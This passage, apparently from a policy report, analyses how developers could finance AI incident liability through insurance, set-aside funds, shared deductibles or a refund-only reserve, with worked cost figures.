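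Pricing is a serious obstacle. In the worked example, an insurer that put the yearly chance of a suspension at 5% would expect to pay out $3.6 million a year, and one that put it at 40% would expect to pay out $28.8 million. A few years of records would hardly be enough to show which estimate is right, and a new model might change the chance of a suspension. Catastrophes are even harder to price because insurers have fewer cases to learn from. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity needs.

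The cost of a set-aside fund is easier to estimate. Suppose the developer in the example had to borrow the $72 million at 8.5%, about the rate at which thezvi says Anthropic's junior debt was trading, and earned 4% on it in safe investments. Holding the fund would cost $3.2 million a year on top of the $14.4 million expected loss. Full insurance would be cheaper only if the premium were below about $17.6 million a year. A small developer that could not borrow on these terms would pay more for the fund, so a uniform requirement could favour the largest companies.

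The effect on recovery also depends on which losses the policy covers. If the insurer covers the developer's lost sales, the developer is under less pressure to bring a model back too early, but it also has less reason to repair the model quickly. If the insurer covers only harm to others, the developer still loses money for every day it keeps a dangerous model offline, but the insurer pays for much of the harm if the developer brings the model back. Making the developer pay part of both kinds of loss would reduce these effects. For example, if the developer had to pay the first $20 million of the $72 million event and a tenth of the rest, it would pay $25.2 million.

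A more modest rule could cover only refunds. A developer with five million subscribers paying $20 a month would need at most $100 million to refund one month's fees to all of them, and setting that figure would not require estimating the odds of a catastrophe. The developer could keep the money in an account that its other creditors cannot reach, so subscribers would get their refunds even if the incident bankrupted the company. Harmed people who were never customers would still need insurance, a common fund or a court.
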